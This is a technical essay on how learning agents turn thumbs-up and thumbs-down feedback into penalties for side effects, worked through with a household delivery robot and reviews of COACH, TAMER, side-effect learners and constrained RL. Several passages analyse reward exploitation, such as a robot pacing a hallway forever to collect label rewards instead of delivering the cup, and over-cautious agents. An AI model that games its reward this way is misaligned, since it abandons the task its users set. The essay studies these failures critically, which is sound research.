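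A slider could convey severity, but none of these experiments tested whether people use it that way. In the experiment with 37 participants, people gave more praise for steps nearer the house, so some of the strength of their feedback reflected progress towards the goal. Each experiment had only one kind of forbidden area (the green cells, the garden or the carpet), so participants had nothing worse or milder to compare it with. They could scold Alex harshly or mildly for stepping on the carpet, but nobody asked them how long a detour he should take to keep it clean.

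A direct test would need at least two kinds of damage, such as a muddy carpet and a broken vase. Researchers could first ask each participant how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid each. They could then check whether the participant's thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback differs between the two, and whether that difference depends on the learner's earlier behavior.

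## What goes wrong when the agent uses the wrong reading?

An agent that misreads the feedback can still behave as intended, because in theory a single algorithm can learn the intended behaviour from all three kinds of feedback. Misreading causes problems when the agent also uses the feedback to estimate how bad a side effect is, or when the layout of its environment changes.

### One algorithm for three kinds of feedback

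Shah and colleagues looked for an algorithm that works whichever kind of feedback the trainer gives. They started from COACH, which uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage in a policy update, and changed it into E-COACH (episodic COACH). At the start of each episode, E-COACH sets its trace e to zero. After action number t, counting from 0, it updates

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), and then θ ← θ + αγᵗfe.

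The trace doesn't fade, so each piece of feedback affects the probabilities of all the actions so far in the episode. The factor γᵗ gives less weight to later feedback.

If we group these updates by action, each action gets credit for the discounted sum of the feedback that followed it. When the feedback is the reward, this sum is on average Q(s, a). E-COACH therefore moves the policy in the direction that raises the expected return fastest, as the standard algorithm REINFORCE does. This result is only approximate unless the learning rate is small, because the proof assumes the policy is fixed during an episode, while the algorithm changes it at every step.

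Under advantage feedback, an action also gets credit for later feedback, but later advantages average to zero. This leaves only the action's own advantage, so the direction is the same.

Policy feedback is 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other. In the proof, these labels are the rewards of a second problem. An agent that always picks the intended action earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each deviation removes a term, so the policy that earns the most is the one the trainer intended.

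The original COACH lacks the factor γᵗ, so it behaves as if the future counted in full. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with five states. From the middle one, going left is worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10. Right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH would still learn to go left. They say COACH settles on a poor policy under policy feedback for the same reason. That seems doubtful for a task that never ends, because a policy that earns 1 at every step is best at any discount factor. They say in their abstract that COACH can behave sub-optimally under advantage feedback, but in the body they accept the original argument that it should converge. The delivery robot doesn't discount, so the missing factor makes no difference to it.

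Shah and colleagues also compared E-COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on a 10 × 10 grid. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action value and updates it by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(f + γV(s′)),

where V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. They ran ten copies of each learner for 150 episodes and cut off any episode after 1,000 steps. E-COACH and Q-learning maximised reward under all three kinds of feedback. TAMER coped with policy feedback but did badly with one-step rewards, because it never looks beyond the next piece of feedback. It also had difficulty with advantage feedback, although Shah and colleagues note that it did well with such feedback in other experiments. Q-learning's success with advantages has no proof behind it, since the feedback changes whenever the policy does.

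### What the proofs leave open

The reward and advantage proofs require exact numbers, which a trainer with two buttons cannot give. If the trainer gives only the sign, the early robot, which breaks the vase in 80% of its deliveries, gets −1 for the vase route and +1 for the other two routes. Its average feedback is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 instead of 0, so later feedback no longer cancels out.

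The policy proof applies to two-valued feedback, but it concerns only behaviour. It holds only if the policies that are best under the labels are also best for the trainer. Shah and colleagues assume nothing about how close the labels are to the trainer's real rewards, so the guarantee does not cover the severity of side effects.

They also bound what the trainer loses if the agent learns the intended policy imperfectly. The loss is at most Wδ, where δ is the average total difference in action probabilities and W is the larger of the absolute values of the best and worst policies from the start. Suppose the robot takes the detour in 95% of deliveries and the vase route in 5%. Then δ is 0.1 and W is 24, so the bound is 2.4 steps per delivery, while the true loss is 0.05 × 17 = 0.85. If the vase were worth 2,000 steps, the same robot would lose about 100 steps per delivery, and the bound would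 be about 200. The trainer would give the same labels in both cases, so the robot would have no reason to be more careful with the more valuable vase.

### Labels as rewards in a task that ends

The policy proof adds up the labels for ever, but a delivery ends. Once the robot hands over the cup, it stops earning 1s.

Suppose the robot is in the hallway, one step from the living room. Finishing earns 1. If it steps back instead, it earns 0, and its next step forward earns 1 again. By repeating this for ever it earns

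γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²),

which is about 50 at γ = 0.99. Pacing beats finishing whenever γ is above roughly 0.62. The trainer has labelled every step correctly, and the best policy for those labels still never delivers the cup. The proof holds for tasks that go on for ever, and it would hold for the delivery if the robot kept earning 1 at each step after finishing. Shah and colleagues don't report this failure in their grid, but they don't give the discount factor or explain what happened to the feedback after the agent reached the goal, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter.

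Storing a thumbs-down as −1 instead of 0 removes this loop, because each step back cancels a step forward, but it doesn't remove every loop. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, 92% of participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. As thumbs, that sequence adds up to +2. When a single dog walked round such a loop after a week of training, 24 of the 37 people teaching it still gave it more reward than punishment overall.

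*ViStep-RL* (2026) shows that a reward based on an agent's measured progress before and after a step adds up to zero on every loop if and only if it is a difference of potentials. The robot only needs every loop to total zero or less, and a penalty that was a difference of potentials would cancel out over a complete delivery anyway. Storing 0 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one keeps every loop at or below zero. Finishing by the intended route then gives a total of 0, and any loop that contains a wrong step gives a negative total.

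### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most algorithms that learn from choices between two stretches of behaviour assume that people prefer the one with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* shows that if people judge by optimal advantage instead, the algorithm learns the optimal advantage and then mistakenly uses it as a reward.

The mistake is harmless when the values are exact. In every state, the optimal advantage of the best action is 0 and that of any other action is negative. The most an agent can earn from any state is therefore 0, whatever the discount factor, and it earns 0 by always taking the best action. The theorem covers any reward function whose highest value in every state is 0, including the 0 and −1 labels for the delivery robot.

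Learned values are less dependable. If the two stretches are equally long, adding the same constant to every step changes no comparison, so the data cannot determine the constant. Suppose the first step of each delivery route scores that route's optimal advantage (−17 for the vase, −2 for the rug and 0 for the detour) and the later steps score 0. A constant of −1 per step gives totals of −21, −6 and −7, and the robot crosses the rug because that route is shorter than the detour. With a constant of +2, a step forward scores 2 and a step back, which wastes two steps, scores 0, so the robot paces the hallway forever, gaining 2 with each step forward.

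The paper's experiments show the same pattern. They compare using the learned function as a reward with taking the action that has the highest learned advantage. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict the better method from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the best policy ended the task. The researchers recommend that the stretches people compare include steps after the end of a task, with a reward of 0. This moved the best action's score closer to 0 but not all the way. All the preferences in these experiments were simulated.

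With thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, the designer sets the constant by choosing what number a thumbs-up stands for, so the data no longer leave it undetermined. The theorem does not extend to the advantages that COACH expects, because the best action's advantage stays above 0 until the robot always takes that action.

A side-effect learner can also go wrong because it has a task reward. Suppose it treats the optimal advantages as penalties and adds them to the task reward of −1 per step. The totals are again −21, −6 and −7, and the robot dirties the rug. It has in effect learned harms of 17 and 2 instead of 20 and 5. Each is 3 too low because the advantage already includes the 3 extra steps of the detour, and the task reward counts them again.

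### Three misreadings in the house

Suppose a learner keeps a penalty for each kind of damage and learns only from thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The early robot crosses the rug and gets a thumbs-up, because the trainer is glad that it didn't break the vase this time. The learner concludes that crossing the rug is harmless. If it has also given the vase a penalty of 10, it scores the vase route −14, the rug route −4 and the detour −7, so it crosses the rug on every delivery. By the trainer's own penalties, the rug route scores −9, which is worse than the detour's −7.

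The mistake is hard to undo. Once the robot always crosses the rug, a trainer who judges by advantage stays silent. If the robot tries the detour, it gets a thumbs-up, but the learner already treats the detour as harmless, so the feedback changes nothing. Yet the trainer would have given the original thumbs-up even if the stain had been as bad as 18 steps.

If the trainer gives a thumbs-up for crossing the rug while the hallway is blocked, the robot learns the same penalty of 0, and the error can spread to other rooms. Suppose the robot later works in a bedroom with a similar rug, where crossing takes 4 steps and walking round takes 5. It compares −4 with −5 and walks across. The trainer values crossing at −9 and walking round at −5, because crossing does 5 steps' worth of damage to save one step. A robot that recognises rugs by camera would repeat this mistake in every room with such a rug.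 The robot should have stored the approval together with the routes that were open at the time.

In the third case, the trainer gives a thumbs-down whenever the robot damages something, to mean only that damage occurred. The learner treats each thumbs-down as a ban. Then someone blocks the hallway, and the only harmless route is 60 steps long, out of the front door and round the house. The robot takes that route, although the trainer would rather have it cross the rug at a cost of 9, or even break the vase at a cost of 24.

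A ban sets no limit on the length of a detour, and if there is no harmless route, the robot with the ban stays in the kitchen with the cup. A large fixed penalty does set a limit, but the designer chooses it. With the penalty of 100 that Loftin and colleagues used in their obstacle simulation, the robot would accept any harmless route shorter than 104 steps. This trainer won't correct the long walk, because it damages nothing.

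### What carries over to a new floor plan

The table shows which route the robot takes after each of three separate changes to the original floor plan, depending on what it has stored. The robot attaches advantages and policy labels to routes, and penalties to the damage itself.

| Stored by the robot | Original house | Detour takes 12 steps | Hallway blocked | Vase moved out of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
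| Penalties of 20 and 5 | Detour | Rug | Rug | Former vase route |
| Penalties of 10 and 10 | Detour | Detour | Vase or rug | Former vase route |
| Optimal advantages | Detour | Detour | Rug | Detour |
| Policy labels | Detour | Detour | Vase or rug | Detour |
| Trainer's choice | Detour | Rug | Rug | Former vase route |

Correct penalties give the right route every time, because the robot can recombine them with new step counts. Even the crude penalties of 10 let it use the short route once the vase is out of the way. The optimal advantages help when the hallway is blocked, but not after the other two changes. Advantages measured against the robot's current behaviour would lead to the same choices, provided they were exact and all measured against the same policy. From the policy labels, the robot can learn only which route was right before the changes.

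*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* also gives better generalisation to changed environments as a reason to learn a reward function, but does not test that claim. Knox and Stone's blocked-path experiment, in which no short-sighted agent found the goal, offers some direct evidence for it.

But storing thumbs as penalties doesn't guarantee that they will carry over to new situations. Knox and Stone note that a reward function learned from a person can encode the goal of the task, the trainer's preferred policy or a mixture of the two. A reward of −1 for each step taken before reaching the goal is still useful when a path closes, because the purpose of the task is the same, but a function that records which steps the trainer considered right encodes the old route. If the robot's trainer gave a thumbs-down to a pointless backward step in the hallway, a learner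 that stores every thumbs-down as damage would penalize that step. When the robot later has to carry the empty cup back to the kitchen, it would avoid the hallway as if walking through it caused damage.

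## What do existing side-effect learners do with a thumbs-down?

A side-effect learner has good reason to store a penalty for the damage itself, because that penalty still applies when the floor plan changes. But each thumbs-down has to be turned into a number, and in the systems described here, the designers chose that number before the trainer gave any feedback. The systems differ mainly in what other information they collect from the trainer and in how they keep the agent from taking extreme measures to avoid a small harm.

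### Approval stored as 0 or k

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed the method that ranks the task above side effects, and their 2022 article extended it. The agent collects feedback, fits a model that predicts the penalty for each action in each state, and plans again with that penalty as a second objective.

The agent collects approval by asking about randomly chosen state-action pairs, one at a time. It stores a penalty of 0 for an approved action and a fixed penalty k for a disapproved one. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, a short paper from 2020, uses the same rule. In their 2022 experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues set k to the largest penalty in the problem, which they knew because they had written the penalties themselves. To set k this way in a real house,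 the designer would need to know how bad the worst accident is before collecting any feedback.

This is closest to the reward reading, but limited to damage. The trainer judges an action by what it does to the surroundings, regardless of what the agent usually does or what else it could have done. Such a trainer would disapprove of crossing the rug even when the hallway is blocked. A trainer who judges by advantage would mislead the agent, because a thumbs-down for a slow but harmless detour would become a penalty of k. Asking about isolated actions may make this less likely, because the trainer sees no habit to compare them with. However, Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that people may find isolated actions hard to judge.

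### Strict and lenient approvers

The 2022 experiments simulate a strict approver, who disapproves of every action that causes damage, and a lenient one, who disapproves only of severe damage. For the delivery robot, suppose k is 20, the harm of a broken vase. With the strict approver, the three steps on the rug again count separately, so the robot learns a penalty of 20 for the vase and 60 for the rug. The lenient approver objects only to the vase, so the robot learns 20 for the vase and 0 for the rug.

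The robot then minimises the learned penalty within its slack of extra steps, which the user has to set if no harmless route exists.

| Feedback | Penalties for vase and rug | Original house | Detour takes 12 steps | Hallway blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | 20 and 5 | Detour | Detour | Rug |
| Strict approval | 20 and 60 | Detour | Detour | Vase |
| Lenient approval | 20 and 0 | Rug | Rug | Rug |
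| Trainer's choice | | Detour | Rug | Rug |

After strict approval, the robot behaves correctly in the original house but breaks the vase when the hallway is blocked. After lenient approval, it behaves correctly in both of the changed houses, but only because it never learned anything about the rug. Even exact penalties fail with the 12-step detour, because the algorithm allows a slack of 8 steps and the robot uses all of it. If the owner lowered the slack to 5, which rules out the detour, the robot would cross the rug with exact penalties but break the vase after strict approval.

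The simulations show a similar pattern. Saisubramanian and colleagues used two 15 × 15 grid worlds, one in which the agent pushes a box across different floor surfaces and one in which it drives through puddles. Severe damage carried a penalty of 10 and mild damage 5. When the agent could avoid all damage, strict approval reduced it considerably with 500 queries, as did exact penalties. Lenient approval was less effective because the agent learned nothing about mild damage. When the box would damage the floor on every path, strict approval worked less well because the agent couldn't tell mild damage from severe.

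The good result for strict approval is weaker evidence than it looks. In problems with a harmless plan, the slack was typically within 15% of the task's cost, so avoiding damage added little to that cost and almost any penalty would have led to the right behaviour. The delivery robot's detour, by contrast, adds 75% to the cost of its task.

Saisubramanian and colleagues say their method handles side effects of different magnitudes, which most earlier methods could not. That is true if the trainer gives exact penalties. They acknowledge that strict approval can't distinguish mild side effects from severe ones, and suggest that a more complex form of approval could teach the agent several levels of severity.

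### Applying the slack

The algorithm does not apply the slack to a route as a whole. In each state, the agent may choose only actions whose task value is within

η = (1 − γ)δ

of the best action's value, where δ is the slack for the whole task. If the agent loses η at every step for ever, its discounted loss adds up to exactly δ. But a delivery ends. At γ = 0.95, the value in the experiments, seven steps can use up only about 30% of δ. Taken literally, this formula would rule out the detour whose extra cost determined the slack in the first place. The agents in the experiments did avoid damage, so the software may have applied the slack differently. The table above treats it as a limit on the whole delivery, which is how Saisubramanian and colleagues define it.

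For problems with unavoidable damage, they set the slack to 15% of the task's cost. A 4-step delivery would get 0.6 steps of slack, which is enough to choose between the vase and the rug but not to take an extra step.

Their article also offers a way out that requires no learning by the agent, which is to let the owner rearrange the house. A program or a person compares possible changes, such as moving a table or removing a rug, and picks the one with the highest value of

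reduction in side-effect penalty − cost of the change.

Moving the vase would solve the delivery robot's problem. But the formula measures the harm and the effort of moving things in the same unit, so whoever applies it must already know how severe the harm is.

### How other feedback distorts the penalty

Saisubramanian and colleagues compare approval with several other kinds of feedback. With corrections, a person watches the agent carry out its plan, stops it before an unacceptable action, and names an acceptable one. The agent then stores k for every other action in that state. With demonstrations, the person performs the whole task, and the agent stores k wherever its own plan differs.

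Both treat anything the person did not choose as damage, which is the optimal-action reading. Suppose the owner stops the robot on its way to the vase and sends it through the hallway. The robot correctly penalizes the vase and rug routes, but it would also give the same penalty to a harmless route through the dining room.

Learning from corrections took the fewest samples in the experiments, but it requires someone to watch the agent constantly. More demonstrations did not always reduce the damage. They gave the agent few examples of harmful actions and no information about places the demonstrator never went.

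The agent could also explore in a simulator that gave the exact penalty of each action. It then learned mostly about the area around its usual route, whereas random queries covered much more of the driving world. This narrower coverage was often enough because the agent spent most of its time in that area. A household robot trained this way would be less prepared if its usual route were closed.

A learned penalty can also be wrong because the agent doesn't see what causes the damage. In one test, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the box-pushing agent's inputs, leaving only whether it was pushing the box. Pushing the box then got conflicting labels. A model that minimises squared error predicts their average, so if a fifth of the floor were carpet and k were 10, it would predict a penalty of 2 for pushing the box anywhere. That penalty would be low because little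 of the floor is carpeted, not because the damage is mild, and it would rise if the owner bought more carpet.

### Mild, severe and unspecified damage

Anand and Saisubramanian's adaptive querying lets the agent choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The agent classifies every action as harmless, mild or severe, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. It classifies an approved action as harmless. A plain thumbs-down doesn't distinguish mild from severe, so the agent classifies the action as severe. With annotated approval, the trainer also says whether the damage was mild or severe.

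In the simulated room from the 2024 version, breaking a vase on carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. Each move carries a penalty of 1, so an agent with the correct label would take up to 5 extra steps to save a vase on carpet. After a plain thumbs-down, it would take up to 10, twice as many as a person who gave the correct label would think the damage is worth.

The mistake is on the cautious side as long as a harmless route exists. But if one route leads past a vase on carpet and the only other route leads past a vase on hard floor, a plain thumbs-down for each gives both a penalty of 10, and the agent has no reason to prefer the milder accident on carpet.

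Correct categories would not be enough for the delivery robot either. If the trainer calls the broken vase severe and each step on the rug mild, the learned penalties are 10 for the vase and 3 × 5 = 15 for crossing the rug, so the robot breaks the vase when the hallway is blocked. The trainer would have to judge the crossing as a whole to get penalties of 10 and 5. Even then, the vase penalty would be too low, because the vase is worth 20 steps to its owner and no category goes above 10. If the only alternative to the vase route were 15 steps longer, the owner would want the robot to take the longer route, but the robot would break the vase.

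The penalty for harmless actions also affects how far the agent would detour to avoid damage. The later versions set it to 0, but in an earlier workshop paper, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2024), the learned penalties are 1 for harmless actions, 5 for mild damage and 10 for severe damage. Each harmless step therefore counts 2 against the agent, 1 for the move and 1 for the penalty. This lowers the longest detour the agent would accept from 5 extra steps to 2 for mild damage, and from 10 to 4.5 for severe damage.

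This method interprets approval, corrections and demonstrations the same way the slack-based method does. The agent can also show two actions and ask which is safer. It records the chosen action as harmless and the other as severe, even when both are safe or both do damage. If the delivery robot's owner judged damaging the rug to be safer than damaging the vase, the robot would record damaging the rug as harmless.

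### How the agent decides what to ask

The agent first groups states with similar features, for example all positions with a vase on carpet. It asks more questions in groups where recent answers differed most from its predictions. Then it picks the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε)).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, C(f) is the effort it takes, t is the current round number and n_f is how many times the agent has received feedback in that format. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the square root makes the agent try formats it has rarely used. V_f is the average divergence between the labels the agent has stored and the labels its model predicts after training on them.

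The formula divides by V_f, so it favours formats whose labels the model reproduces well, even if the stored labels are wrong. For example, if the agent stores a mild accident as severe and its model then predicts "severe", the divergence is small and plain approval looks useful. The agent finds no conflict unless the person also annotates a similar accident.

In the workshop paper, the simulated person answers a request for plain approval with a probability of 50%, at a cost of 9, and a request for annotated approval with a probability of 60%, at a cost of 7. If divergence is equal, these values make the first term of the formula about 54% higher for annotated approval. It seems odd to assume that a plain thumbs-down takes more effort than one with a severity label. These numbers are assumptions of the simulation, and people at home might find the plain thumbs-down easier.

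### Why annotation did not help approval

The 2024 version tests the method in four simulated settings:

- a city where the robot can damage grass, with more severe damage where there are puddles;
- the room with vases;
- a floor with hazard zones, where the robot can wrap the box it pushes and so prevent damage;
- the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road and every collision is severe.

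Adaptive querying matched or beat the alternatives at keeping the penalty low. But when the agent used only one feedback format, plain and annotated approval performed similarly, and both needed many samples. This is surprising because annotation indicates severity, which a plain thumbs-down does not.

The workshop paper makes a more detailed comparison, with an F1 score for each category. The score is 1 if the model finds every case without false alarms and 0 if it finds none. In the paper's box world, pushing an unwrapped box over wood is mild and pushing it over carpet is severe. The vase results below come from rooms with a harmless route.

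| Feedback | Vases: mild | Vases: severe | Boxes: mild | Boxes: severe | Boxes: overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain approval | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 61.6% |
| Annotated approval | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 61.6% |
| Corrections | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 70.5% |
| Annotated corrections | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 92.3% |
| Adaptive querying | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 83.7% |

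Annotation made a large difference to corrections and none to approval. In the box results, both approval models scored 0.76 on harmless actions, which is what a model would get by calling every action harmless if 61.6% of them were. These models seem not to have learned to recognise any kind of damage yet, which may explain why severity labels didn't help them.

The agent's initial labels may have contributed to this. In the 2024 version's pseudocode, the agent first labels every action in every state as safe, then trains its model on the updated record. If a room has ten vases and the trainer disapproves of breaking one, breaking the other nine is still labeled safe. The model's only inputs are whether there is a vase and whether there is a carpet, so the nine default labels can outweigh the real one. I think this explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The current version,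 published in February 2026, starts with random labels from the three categories instead.

The table also shows that an agent's behaviour may reveal little about what it has learned. With adaptive querying, the model never correctly identified severe damage in the box world, but the agent caused no damage there. It could prevent all damage by taking one extra step to wrap the box, so it didn't need to distinguish mild from severe damage.

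If the agent treats too much damage as severe, it should also take longer than necessary. In the workshop paper, in rooms where some damage was unavoidable, the learning agent needed about 47 steps and an agent with perfect knowledge of the penalties needed about 53. In the later 2024 version, in what appears to be the same setting, the learning agent needed about 63 steps and the agent with perfect knowledge about 54. The margins of error were large, so neither comparison clearly shows that the learning agent was too cautious.

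Nearly all of this feedback was simulated, though for Freeway the researchers used recorded gaze and play from real people. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback the agent gets is immediate and accurate, so it doesn't have to handle the reaction delays and mistaken thumbs that TAMER and Advise do. The 2026 version keeps this assumption but adds a pilot study with 12 people and a study in which 30 people taught a robot arm to move an object without hitting other things. In the paper's example, hitting a cardboard box is mild and hitting a glass bowl is severe. The researchers conclude that choosing the format adaptively is practical and speeds up learning. This conclusion applies to the whole mixture of formats, so it doesn't show that the agent should take a plain thumbs-down to mean severe damage.

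### A limit on damage instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning drops the exchange rate between harm and steps. The agent maximises its task reward subject to a limit on the expected total cost of its unsafe actions:

expected total of c(s, a) ≤ c_max.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learn the cost c from safe-or-unsafe labels. Every action in every state costs either 0 or 1, and the designer supplies c_max. An evaluator watches the agent's behaviour in segments and calls a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe moment. Chirra and colleagues don't let the evaluator count unsafe moments or judge the segment as a whole, because they expect people to do this less consistently. The labels therefore depend only on whether damage occurred, as with strict approval, and not on the agent's habits or on which action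 was best.

If each step of the robot's delivery is a separate segment, the vase route has a cost of 1, the rug route 3 and the detour 0. A limit of 0 makes the robot take the detour however long it is. With a limit of 1, the robot is allowed to break a vase on every delivery but can't cross the rug every time. A limit of 3 permits both routes and gives the robot no reason to prefer the rug. When the hallway is blocked, the trainer wants the robot to choose the rug over the vase, but no value of the limit makes it do so.

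Chirra and colleagues enforce the limit with a Lagrangian multiplier λ, a penalty per unsafe step that rises while the agent is over the limit. In the house, the robot minimises steps + λ × cost, so λ plays the same role as the designer's weight w in the sum of task reward and thumbs. With a limit of 0, λ has to rise above 3 before the robot takes the 7-step detour instead of the vase route, or above 8 if the detour takes 12 steps. The penalty therefore depends on how hard the limit is to meet, and a cheap vase would get the same penalty as an heirloom.

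The owner still has to make a judgement about harm, but now they decide how much damage they will tolerate per delivery instead of how many steps a vase is worth. Chirra and colleagues consider this limit known in many applications. That seems reasonable for a factory with a safety standard, but less so for a living room, especially if a broken vase and a dirty patch of rug both count as 1.

### Labels for longer stretches

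Labelling every step is a lot of work, so the method also accepts labels for longer segments, up to a whole episode. If p(s, a) is the probability that a step is safe, the probability that the whole segment is safe is the product of these values. For long segments this product shrinks towards 0, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and fit an ordinary classifier. Its best estimate is

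p(s, a) = d_safe / (d_safe + d_unsafe),

where d_safe and d_unsafe measure how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The cost is 1 if p is below ½ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the early robot damages something in nine deliveries out of ten and gets one label per delivery. All three routes end with the same step into the living room. That step is harmless but has p = 0.1, so the learner gives it a cost of 1. All the other steps of the vase and rug routes occur only in unsafe deliveries and also cost 1. Both routes then cost 4 and the detour costs 1, so under a limit of 0 the robot could not deliver the cup at all. Once most of the recorded deliveries are safe, the last step's cost falls to 0 and the routes cost 3, 3 and 0. The vase's cost is now the number of steps that belong only to its route.

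With accurate labels and enough data, the learner may mistake a safe step for an unsafe one, but not the reverse, so a policy that respects the limit under the learned cost also respects it under the true cost. However, these errors make the agent too cautious, and the caution can perpetuate itself because an agent that avoids a place never collects evidence that the place is safe. Raising the limit a little improved performance in the one task where Chirra and colleagues tried it, but the right increase depends on an error that nobody can measure beforehand.

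They tested the method on simulated robots and cars, with a cost limit of 0 in seven benchmark tasks and 35 or 40 in four others. In seven of these 11 tasks, it earned at least about 80% of the task reward from the best run of a standard algorithm that used the true cost. In one navigation task with a limit of 40, it earned a reward of 24.7 at an average cost of 35.1, compared with a reward of 26.2 at an average cost of 34.2 when the cost was known.

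Costs learned with a simple point-shaped robot could also be used to train a four-legged one without new feedback. In the navigation task, the four-legged robot's average reward was 1.20, compared with 1.45 for a robot trained with the true cost, and both stayed near the limit. This further supports storing information about the damage instead of the correct route.

A script with access to the true cost provided all the labels. To save effort, the method requests feedback only on episodes with enough new states, but in the navigation task the script still labeled about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Every step needed its own label, for a total of about 7.9 million, far more than the owner of a household robot could give.

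## Can severity be recovered from yes-or-no answers?

A designer could have the robot estimate each harm from the trainer's answers instead of fixing the penalties in advance, but one answer is not enough. Suppose the owner has put the vase away, so the robot chooses only between the rug and the detour, and the trainer judges whether it took the better route. A thumbs-down for crossing the rug then shows that H_rug > 3, because the detour adds 3 steps. A penalty of 4 fits this answer as well as a penalty of 4,000. If the trainer is reliable and the house stays the same, more thumbs-downs for the same choice add no information about H_rug.

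The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. If the reward is the same everywhere, every policy is optimal, so no behaviour can rule that reward out. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policies are optimal. The same policy may also be optimal under two quite different reward functions.

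The delivery robot loses exactly 1 unit of reward per step, which helps determine the scale of the harm because doubling the harm changes which detours are worth taking. But harms of 5 and 500 both make the 7-step detour the best route, so we can't tell them apart from any behaviour in the original house.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in a group gives acceptable results in the intended use. Every penalty above 3 works in the original house, but with the 12-step detour, penalties between 3 and 8 make the robot cross the rug and those above 8 make it go around. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity.

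### Questions with different detours

The 12-step detour is 8 steps longer than the short route. If the trainer gives a thumbs-up for crossing the rug in that house, H_rug must be below 8. Together with the earlier thumbs-down, this places H_rug between 3 and 8.

More detours narrow the range further. Suppose the robot knows only that the harm is at most 40, can try a detour of any length, and has a trainer who approves of the crossing if both routes are equally good. It always picks a detour near the middle of the remaining range:

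| Extra steps for the detour | Thumb for crossing the rug | Remaining range for the rug's harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Up | 0 to 20 |
| 10 | Up | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | Up | 0 to 5 |
| 3 | Down | 3 to 5 |
| 4 | Down | 4 to 5 |

Estimating the rug's harm takes five answers, and no harm in this range takes more than six. A wider range needs only a few more answers, since a range of 4,000 takes twelve. Too narrow a range is worse because it can produce a wrong estimate. If the vase were an heirloom worth 2,000 steps, the trainer would object every time and the robot would settle on a harm between 39 and 40.

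Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a search works in a much more general setting. The person's total reward is the sum of a task reward, which the agent knows, and an unknown reward, which stays the same in every task and covers the person's safety concerns and general preferences. In the proof, the agent designs tasks in which the person can either stay in a state or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The agent changes the task reward for staying, watches what the person does, and halves the range of possible values for the unknown reward each time. The number of demonstrations needed to get within ε of the true value grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

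Each of those demonstrations covers every state at once, whereas a yes-or-no answer covers one choice, so the robot would need up to six answers for each kind of damage.

A household robot also can't lengthen the hallway whenever it wants to. Amin and colleagues consider tasks that arrive in any order. The agent proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal is worse by more than ε. The agent makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of unknown quantities. This bound doesn't ensure that the agent learns how severe the harm is. If the house never changes, the robot can take the right route for years without finding out whether the rug is worth 5 steps or 500. A demonstration also gives the agent more information than a thumbs-down, because it shows the best route.

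### Asking about the threshold directly

The robot could instead ask whether a clean rug is worth 8 extra steps. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study questions like this, which ask whether a reward is at least b. They set b to the middle of the remaining range, so a yes or a no halves it. "Not sure" would be even more useful, because it places the reward close to b, but a trainer with two buttons can't give that answer.

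Most of these questions are unnecessary. Regan and Boutilier generated random problems with 50 unknown rewards and had a program answer truthfully. Their best method concentrated on rewards that could change the agent's plan. It found a near-optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions on average and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100. By then the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total length. Likewise, if the longest detour in the house adds 8 steps, learning whether the vase is worth 20 steps or 35 would not change the robot's plan.

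People may find it hard to say how many steps a vase is worth. Regan and Boutilier point out that a standard gamble can replace that question with a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one. The robot could ask whether the owner would rather have a dirty rug for certain or a 10% chance of a broken vase. The owner would take the chance, because its expected harm is 2 steps and the rug's is 5. The two options would be equally bad at 25%, which shows that breaking the vase is four times as bad as dirtying the rug. A gamble could also let the robot compare breaking an heirloom worth 2,000 steps with much smaller harms, since a 1% chance of breaking it is as bad as 20 steps, provided the owner judges small chances sensibly.

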